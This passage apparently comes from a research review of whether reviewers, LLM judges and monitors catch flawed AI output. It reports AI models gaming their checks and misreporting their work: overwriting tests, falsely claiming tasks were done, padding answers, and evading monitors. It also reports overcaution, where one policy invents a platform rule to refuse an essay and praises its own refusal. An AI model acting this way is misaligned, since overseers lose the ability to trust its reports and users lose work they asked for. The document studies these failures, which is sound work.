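True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, the reviewers ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

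Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and relied on selective quotations or invented statistics that people found convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set, but it was laid out clearly enough that people could easily see the mistake.

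### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up criticising it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the training on the passages, the model learned to give the same answer, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The likely reason is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received none of the story. A policy trained this way usually can't find the right answer, and its reward model can't identify one, so the main way left to raise the score is to sound better.

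Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model that could process it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. Their follow-up doesn't support their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the reward hacking must also have depended on the older model or the old prompt.

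The rerun covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human reviews. It therefore leaves intact the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the claim that this happened under standard training practice no longer holds for the passages. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real reviewers can't check everything either. That is a poor defence of a paper that never mentioned the cuts, though it does describe some alignment research. If nobody has the information that would settle what an honesty test reveals about a future system, developers can't fix the training by supplying it, as they could with the missing pages. The corrected experiment is encouraging for questions where the information does exist. It fits the earlier calculation, in which training removed most errors even when reviewers only slightly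 preferred correct work.

The programming result has held up better. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions there too, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the reward did depend on whether the program worked, at least on two tests, and it resembled what reviewers checked. Its correlation with a reviewer's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two reviewers' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and a reviewer's verdict. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is fairly good evidence that a model trained on reviewers' usual checks can learn to pass them without getting better at the task. However, the evidence comes from one small model from 2024 or earlier and short programs, which are much easier to judge than a safety assessment.

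### Experts who already knew the question

Three minutes is too short for a serious review of research, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave their reviewers much better conditions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, and had the paper's original authors review the result as a conference submission. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing power for experiments. One question, which is close to alignment research, was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works on tables has drifted from the kind of data it was built for.

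The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers mostly left them alone, but did patch a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the agent's judgment. In the personas paper, the traits under study looked hand-picked, the training data was small and poorly justified, and one measure may have been circular. David Africa, its reviewer, thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. In the other paper, the agent tried a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also struggled with the writing. The personas paper was so heavily hedged that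 it was hard to tell what the agent had found.

Both agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study. A second run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

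Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented evidence. The agents dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the problem each time. This is somewhat reassuring, because incompetence that an expert can see does not lead to false confidence. But two rejections can't provide a false-positive rate, since the reviewers never saw a paper that was convincing but wrong. Nor had anyone trained these agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to remove the mistakes reviewers can see and leave the ones they can't.

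The reviewers had also spent months answering the same question, an advantage that a company can't usually count on. If a company needed such reviewers for every automated paper, people would have to do the research first, and delegation would save very little. On the other hand, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so they could have been too harsh. They had no independent answer to check their verdicts against. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The paper discloses this and releases the reviews so that others can judge.

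Blind peer review removes the first of these biases, but the judgment is weaker. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reported that the main programme of ACL 2025, a language-research conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. These cases show that AI-written papers can win approval, but acceptance doesn't establish that the findings were right, because conference reviewers don't have an answer to compare them with and aren't expected to verify every line.

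Approval of this kind is also partly luck. The NeurIPS conference twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can exploit this because AI-written papers take little effort to produce. If a worthless paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and does not have to disclose the rejections.

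### Proofs that looked right

Mathematical proofs should be the easiest kind of theoretical work to review. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5 five new problems from their own speciality, choosing the most valuable set of items when some partly replace others (a tablet is worth less to someone who already has a computer). They meant the problems to take a strong student less than a day, and gave GPT-5 one or two relevant papers but no hints.

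The model produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems. On one of these, it refuted the answer Feldman and Karbasi had expected and proved a different one. Reviewers who only compared its answer with their own would have marked good work wrong. The proofs for the other two problems looked plausible, even convincing, but Feldman and Karbasi found deep flaws when they examined them in detail.

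Some of the errors are easy to understand once found. In the fourth problem, GPT-5 needed to show that a quantity was at least a certain size. It derived a lower bound that included a factor of at most one, then dropped the factor, even though this makes the bound larger. Knowing that a number is at least half of ten does not show that it is at least ten. Elsewhere in the same proof, GPT-5 supported a doubtful step with a justification for a different claim, which might well reassure a reader in a hurry.

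The proof for the fifth problem contains a similar error. The algorithm picks one of several groups at random and removes it, and each item belongs to at least one group. According to the proof, if there are ten groups, the chance of losing a given item is at most one in ten. It should be "at least", because an item that belongs to more than one group is more likely to be removed. The rest of the sentence is correct, but the argument that follows depends on the wrong bound.

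The judges here were two specialists who had written the problems, and they checked the reasoning line by line. That took so long that they tested only one model on five problems.

*OEIS Open* (2026) tested models newer than GPT-5 on open conjectures. The best two resolved 43 to 44 per cent of a random sample with a budget of $200 per conjecture, and success rates were still rising with spending. The conjectures are written in a formal language, so a program can check the proofs. This makes the result good evidence that models can now prove much more than GPT-5 could. It doesn't measure how often the same models write a wrong proof in ordinary prose that a reader accepts, which is the rate that matters for arguments nobody can formalise.

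### Persuasion and automation bias

A reviewer may have to judge an argument by a system that argues more persuasively than any colleague. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy, chatted by text with a debater or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

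The study measured changes in opinion and donations, which is different from measuring whether AI can deceive a reviewer. It had no answer key, so a person who changed their mind may have moved towards the truth or away from it. The AI systems were following instructions to persuade. Participants had no reason to look for mistakes, whereas a reviewer is supposed to look for them and can spend days doing so. The experiment did not resemble alignment research in other ways either. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

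Much of the AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying more information than a person can in the same time. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An agent that submits several hundred experiments supplies far more information than the AI did in these debates. Knowing more about the issue helped people only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

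Reviewers may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it deserves. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. In their own experiment, though, laziness doesn't explain why reviewers got worse. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's RLHF training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

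That rules out reduced effort as the cause of the change, but it doesn't measure automation bias. Researchers could measure it by showing two groups the same argument and telling only one group that a machine wrote it. Experts might even trust an argument less when they know a machine wrote it, as Africa and Nguyen may have when they reviewed papers they knew were AI-written. Reviewers are also more likely to become complacent after a long run of good work. About half of the model's answers on the passages were wrong, so the reviewers never had such a run. People who review a mature research agent's work may see hundreds of sound papers before one with a serious flaw.

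### Why these studies need an answer key

Researchers can calculate a false-positive rate, like the weak-to-strong score, only for questions with known answers. They make these questions hard by limiting the reviewer's time, information or expertise. More time would presumably have helped the people who had three minutes with a long passage, but reviewers of a hard-to-supervise question might still be wrong after a year.

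An answer key made by people will contain their mistakes. If all the untimed readers of a passage misunderstood it in the same way, a model that repeated their misunderstanding would be marked correct, and so would the reviewers who approved its answer. The measured false-positive rate leaves out all such errors. Tests of review aids, such as debate between models, have the same problem.

The fifth problem in the *Gödel Test* is a partial exception. Feldman and Karbasi didn't know the answer, and after studying GPT-5's attempt they decided the problem was harder than they had thought. They could still reject the proof by checking its steps, but reviewers have no equally reliable way to check an argument about what a safety test shows.

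## Experiments that train a model against an LLM judge

Human reviewers work slowly and charge for their time, so the studies of them are small. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, is much faster. In one of the experiments below, a judge graded 76,800 answers in about five hours. Researchers can therefore complete a training run against one judge, repeat it with another, and compare the grades at every stage with a better measure of quality.

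### How a judge's grades change a model

Developers use an LLM judge to grade essays and other work that no program can check, and sometimes to grade mathematical answers that can be written in many equivalent ways. They may give the judge only the question and the model's answer, or they may also include a correct answer or a list of criteria to grade against.

Most of the experiments here train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. At each step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the judge grades each one. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers (grade 1) and rejects the other six (grade 0), so the mean grade is 0.25. The method subtracts this mean from each grade and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the grades vary and is about 0.46 here. The result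 is the answer's advantage, which is about +1.6 for each accepted answer and −0.5 for each rejected one. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the next step begins with new questions.

An accepted answer counts for more when the judge accepts few others. Its advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, and about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Correctness affects the advantage only through the judge's grade, so a single wrong answer that the judge accepts can have a large effect when it rejects all the honest attempts.

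### The score rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described a pattern that later studies have repeatedly found. Their experiments used reward models, which output a score without any explanation. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, calling it the gold standard, and used a second, the proxy, to supply the reward. As training continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

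They measured training by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the same answers. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first grows roughly with the square root of this distance, so moving four times as far only about doubles the gain. Beyond some point, moving further makes the policy worse. That point depends on how many comparisons between answers the proxy learned from.

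In practice, the developer sees only the proxy's score, and cannot tell from it when the gold score has peaked and training should stop. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies did better overall but overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. A KL penalty, a common precaution that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

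### Judges that reason, and a policy that deceived them

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which graded answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller models on about 164,000 examples to imitate its grades. Some of these smaller judges gave a grade immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 separate requests.

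The judges without reasoning reproduced the older pattern. Most policies reached the highest possible grade from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's grades rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy was severely hacking its reward by the end, even against a judge with 14 billion parameters.

Policies trained against reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters earned nearly perfect grades from those judges. The gold judge's grades also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. On these grades alone, reasoning seemed to prevent reward hacking.

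In one answer that Liu and colleagues read, the policy was asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. It refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It marked its answer as finished, added a note praising the refusal, and then made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, because policies in a pilot had tried them. Rewriting the instructions to target this pattern didn't help.

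The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. The Arena-Hard benchmark scores a model by how often GPT-4.1 prefers its answers to those of a baseline model. In creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4), although it had only eight billion parameters and had learned to refuse requests and praise its refusals. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1 per cent. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 per cent on those prompts, within a point of o3. It did this partly by adding requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for the user's.

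The judges' accuracy before training did not predict how the gold judge would score the resulting policies. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A developer choosing by this figure would have picked the larger judge, and the gold judge's scores for the resulting policies would have collapsed. A second four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not copied the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, but its policies scored well only with the judge that trained them.

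Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential to the better results. This may be because a small judge that copies a large judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so both miss the same flaws. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the high gold grades were evidence of shared errors, much like agreement among ten papers that rest on the same false assumption.

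A person would reject the refused essay within seconds, so this experiment provides little evidence about subtle mistakes. But it shows how badly a second machine judge can fail as an independent check, even one many times larger than the policy. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and newer judges may well detect this trick. The two other policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the effect depends partly on the model being trained.

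### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Testers can find a judge's flaws by showing it bad answers and counting how many it accepts. This doesn't show which flaws matter in training, because the policy may never write answers that exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply these two rates by the number of answers in a training step to get the trick's exposure, which is the expected number of times per step that the policy is rewarded for the trick.

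The researchers trained a policy model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The judge compared each answer with the correct one. A separate program also checked whether each answer was right, but its verdicts were not used in training. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including stray punctuation, the opening words of an argument with no argument after them, bare claims to be correct, and fake instructions to the grader. Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems.

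In one run, two kinds of worthless answer competed. One cited an advanced method as evidence that it was correct, and the other presented the same claim as the start of an explanation.

| | Claim of authority | Claim posing as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected number among 256 answers | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Share that the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
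| Exposure (accepted per step) | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The judge was more likely to accept the supposed explanation, so a test of the judge alone would have identified it as the greater danger. The claim of authority had higher exposure, because the policy wrote it more than three times as often. Before training, Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the claim of authority first, between steps 44 and 153. It did so at step 60. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers using it had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

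The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the first trick in six of these runs, and the policy's habits alone predicted it in two. Exposure also predicted the first trick in six additional runs, which the researchers designed so that one of the two factors pointed to the wrong trick.

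A judge's overall accuracy was again a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge correctly assessed 97.9 per cent of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 per cent for the model its developers had built it from. In three pairs of runs on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge every time and the less accurate one only once. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the kinds of worthless answer.

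In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject the trick that had worked before. The policy used a different trick, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even tricks with high exposure failed to spread. The judges' error rate was the same on both sets, at 14.7 per cent of worthless answers accepted. The difference arose because an answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the others in its group. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. The two sets also came partly from different sources, which may explain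 some of the difference.

Exposure predicts only which trick the policy learns first. Once most responses in each group use that trick, the mean grade approaches the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only something the judge accepts more often can still become more common. When the researchers repeated the run in the table with a different random seed, the claim of authority took hold at step 50 and the supposed explanation at step 70. By the end of training, the supposed explanation had replaced the claim of authority. Over a long run, what the judge accepts most often may therefore matter more than what the policy initially tends to produce.

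These results depend on flaws that the researchers planted. The original policy wrote worthless answers of these kinds in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and unmodified policies exploited nothing in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore first trained the policy on examples of the tricks, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3 to 3.8 per cent in the six later ones. The experiment is good evidence about which trick spreads first when a policy already produces several, but it doesn't show how often such tricks arise naturally. It also covers only one small model and a fixed list of known flaws, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a flaw that isn't on the list.

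One of the seven judges accepted none of the 14 tricks on more than 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it. It had only half a billion parameters, but its developers had built it specifically to compare answers with a reference. For clear-cut questions with a known answer, a narrow judge may be safer than a more capable general one.

### Grading with a rubric

A request for medical advice or a research plan has no single correct answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request, and use the resulting score as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a fixed set of written principles.

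Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad because the rubric leaves something out. A better judge can fix only the first problem.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

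score = true quality + bias + noise.

The judge's bias might favour answers that are long, flattering, or full of claims about their own quality. Suppose a plain answer deserves a 7 and gets it, while a worse answer deserves a 5 but gains 3 points for its length and its confident claims to meet the criteria. The worse answer scores 8, so training favours it. In this model, reward hacking means that training increases the points the policy's answers gain from bias instead of their quality.

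*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program could compute the true quality of a model's answers exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action by a software agent. The program could apply the rules to all 124,416 possible situations, so it could work out which features of a situation had settled the decision. Training on this exact measure raised the model's score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 out of 1.

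The researchers then trained the same model with a checker that rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features can never make a sufficient list insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. The checker's average score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The failure came from the rubric, which had no criterion against padding, and not from a weakness of a language model, since the checker was a program.

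Random errors also did harm. When the checker misread each feature with a probability of 15 per cent, about 80 per cent of the explanations contained at least one misreading, and both runs ended below the model's starting score. In most comparisons, though, checkers that graded too generously did more damage than ones that graded too harshly, for the same number of wrongly ranked explanations. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, the effect was in the same direction, but the damage was much smaller.

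They also tried an LLM judge, which had the narrow job of identifying the features an explanation cited. The model trained this way scored 0.865, practically the same as those trained on the exact measure. This is a single run on an unusually clear-cut task, but it counts against any claim that training on an LLM judge must lead to reward hacking. Before training, the researchers found that the judge preferred the worse of two explanations 9 per cent of the time. They recommend this test because it measures whether the judge ranks answers correctly, which is most of what GRPO uses.

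More detailed rubrics do not always prevent a policy from exploiting its judge. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for every request and gave these rubrics to a judge without reasoning. The rubrics raised that judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a simple countermeasure, which is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is dropped. A stronger judge that had no part in the training rated the resulting answers up to 3 per cent higher on medical questions and up to 7 per cent higher on research questions. These gains are modest, and the stronger judge may have biases of its own. The method also can't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

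*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training. Its method simulates how a policy might exploit the rubric, looks for defects in the resulting answers, and revises the rubric to penalise them. Rubrics that change during training, by contrast, adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown. The simulation can still expose only tricks that the simulating model produces and that a person or model recognises as defects.

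### Avoiding the steepest rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) change the training procedure without changing the judge. They argue that many hacks depend on small details. A wrong answer with strange formatting may get a high grade that disappears when the formatting changes slightly, whereas a right answer should get a good grade in many wordings. Gradient regularisation therefore penalises the policy when small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply.

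The experiment tested this on school mathematics, using an LLM judge that could see the correct answer and graded from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test questions that the policies actually answered correctly after training on either the judge's grades or an exact check of the answer.

| Policy size and reward | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
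| 0.5 billion parameters, LLM judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, LLM judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a safeguard, training against the judge nearly destroyed the larger policy's ability to answer the questions. Ackermann and colleagues observed that the smaller policy tended to add unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, which raised its grades. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and did better than the KL penalty for both policies. But it recovered only part of the performance lost to the weak judge, leaving the policies 15 and 8 points behind those trained with both gradient regularisation and an exact check.

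The KL penalty was much more useful here than in the earlier experiments, where Liu and colleagues found that it could not prevent reward hacking. This is probably because the penalty works rather like stopping training early. It can prevent a collapse by keeping the policy close to where it started, but it doesn't make the judge more reliable further away.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. They didn't observe this, but it would be expected if a judge consistently makes the same mistake. If a reviewer accepts a bad argument however it is worded, its high grade is as stable as a good argument's. The method therefore seems to work best against brittle tricks and worst against the systematic errors that define hard-to-supervise questions.

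### Adding a monitor to catch reward hacking

A developer can also add a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of cheating, and penalise the policy whenever the monitor flags something. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on a four-billion-parameter policy in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The policy could exploit its reward by overwriting the tests in a coding task, agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses about their illness, or filling biographies with invented facts. The researchers planted no examples of this behaviour, but every unmonitored run in the standard version of the coding task learned to cheat. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require the kind of seeding that Lyu and colleagues used.

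A simple monitor helped little, and most of the coding runs still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor that was right only 70 per cent of the time worked at least as well as real monitors that had been at least that accurate before training. This is because a policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones.

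During training, the policy's cheating changed in ways that made it harder to detect. For example, 5 per cent of cheating answers included an explanation after the code when the policy trained without a monitor, compared with 29 per cent when it trained with one. The LLM monitor was slightly more likely to miss cheating with such an explanation. In the three runs that the researchers examined, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43 per cent over training. Three other judges' accuracy on the same answers fell by 30 to 34 per cent, although the policy had never trained against them. A second judge held in reserve would therefore have given a company much less protection than it expected.

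Four LLM monitors performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it and let less cheating through. Having the monitor reason before answering improved one model and made another worse. This is consistent with the other experiments, in which extra reasoning changed which tricks worked but did not reliably prevent them.

Weak or rare penalties failed to stop the cheating. Strong penalties suppressed it but gave the policy a stronger incentive to change whatever the monitor was measuring, especially when the monitor was a probe, a small program that reads the policy's internal activity. Leaving suspicious answers out of the training data instead of penalising them stopped the policy's internal activity from shifting to escape the probe, but the policy could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

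Easier problems also reduced cheating. On an easier set of coding tasks, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs cheated, compared with all of them on the hard set, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Combining easier problems with a more sensitive and more capable judge reduced sycophancy in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the same combination fully suppressed the reward hacking, while a monitor based on a probe achieved little. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring does not replace careful task design. They could also measure success because they knew what the loophole was, but a developer often won't know this.

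### How far the results apply to human reviewers

If a person replaced the LLM judge in the training step described above and approved the same two answers out of eight, the policy would change in the same way. Training against human reviewers should therefore also select for answers that win approval. This is consistent with the study in which training on human approval raised reviewers' false-positive rate.

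The effect of difficulty should also carry over, provided that reviewers notice when most attempts fail. The hard problems in these experiments were hard for the policy to solve but not especially hard to judge, and Lyu and colleagues even gave their judges the correct answers. If honest attempts at a research question nearly always fail and reviewers notice, the rare flawed attempt that they approve will have a large advantage. Alignment research has many questions of this kind, and reviewers are unreliable on some of them too. But if reviewers approve almost everything because they can't tell good work from bad, the grades barely differ and each training step changes little, so the policy keeps its existing errors and adds new ones only slowly.

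Ordinary research errors also occur without being taught, whereas the worthless answers that Lyu and colleagues studied were so rare that the researchers had to teach them to the policy. In the earlier invented example of selection by approval, one research output in ten was subtly wrong and reviewers approved 90 per cent of those. With 256 outputs per step, that would be an exposure of about 23 approved errors, and no trick in the main experiment took hold with an exposure below 1.9. The comparison is rough, because unintentional errors differ from one another and training can spread only what they have in common. It could spread a habit of overstating conclusions, but not an isolated slip in a calculation.

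People can't judge as many answers as a machine can. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 76,800 answers in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, they would need 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Before the first trick took hold in those runs, it had typically been rewarded several hundred times, and a panel that reads a few hundred papers would seldom approve one trick so often. The panel's small number of judgments no longer gives this protection if the developer uses RLHF, because the policy is then trained against a reward model that imitates the panel. The policy can query that model as often as training allows, and can exploit both the panel's blind spots and the reward model's own.

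Unlike a fixed judge, human reviewers can also compare notes, become suspicious when every paper uses the same argument, and change their standards partway through. They would not accept a single punctuation mark as the solution to a problem. We can therefore infer little about which mistakes people would miss from the particular flaws found in these judges.

The researchers could also compare the judge with something better, such as an exact check or a stronger model. Even the stronger model was not enough for Liu and colleagues, who discovered the deception only when they read the answers themselves. Reading them worked because the answers were obviously bad to a person. When the output is a report on whether the next AI system is safe, careful reading by people is usually the last check available.

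## What has been observed in AI systems in use

The experiments described so far used models that researchers trained for a study, or agents working on a problem the researchers chose. Companies also test the models they sell, and people who use those models every day have described what goes wrong. This evidence is less tidy, but it concerns the kind of system that would do alignment research.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

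When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran beforehand. In one common test, testers give the model a programming task that nobody could complete honestly. The model should say so. If it claims success instead, the claim must be false, so testers can count false reports without judging the quality of the work.

The 29 per cent figure that Bowkis and colleagues cite for GPT-5.5 comes from a test of this kind by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. OpenAI reports in its card for the model that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. This was one of several tests Apollo ran for covert action, meaning that a model strategically misrepresents or hides something users or developers would consider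 important. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive in the others.

The 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 is how often the model tried to cheat the tests, whatever it said afterwards. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blogger's account of Anthropic's card, gives the results for five models, with and without an added instruction not to cheat.

| Model | No added instruction | Told not to cheat |
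|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 attempts in each condition. If so, Mythos Preview cheated only three fewer times than Opus 4.7 without the instruction, which could easily be chance. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is harder to dismiss, since it would have reduced the number of cheats from 18 to 5. Opus 4.7 had apparently become much better at obeying a request not to cheat, but was no less likely to cheat without one.

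Anthropic ran a similar test with impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the company's evaluations, Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3 per cent of these tasks, and on 3.8 per cent when told not to. Opus 4.6, an older model, cheated more often when told not to, on 31.6 per cent of tasks compared with 24.0 per cent without the instruction.

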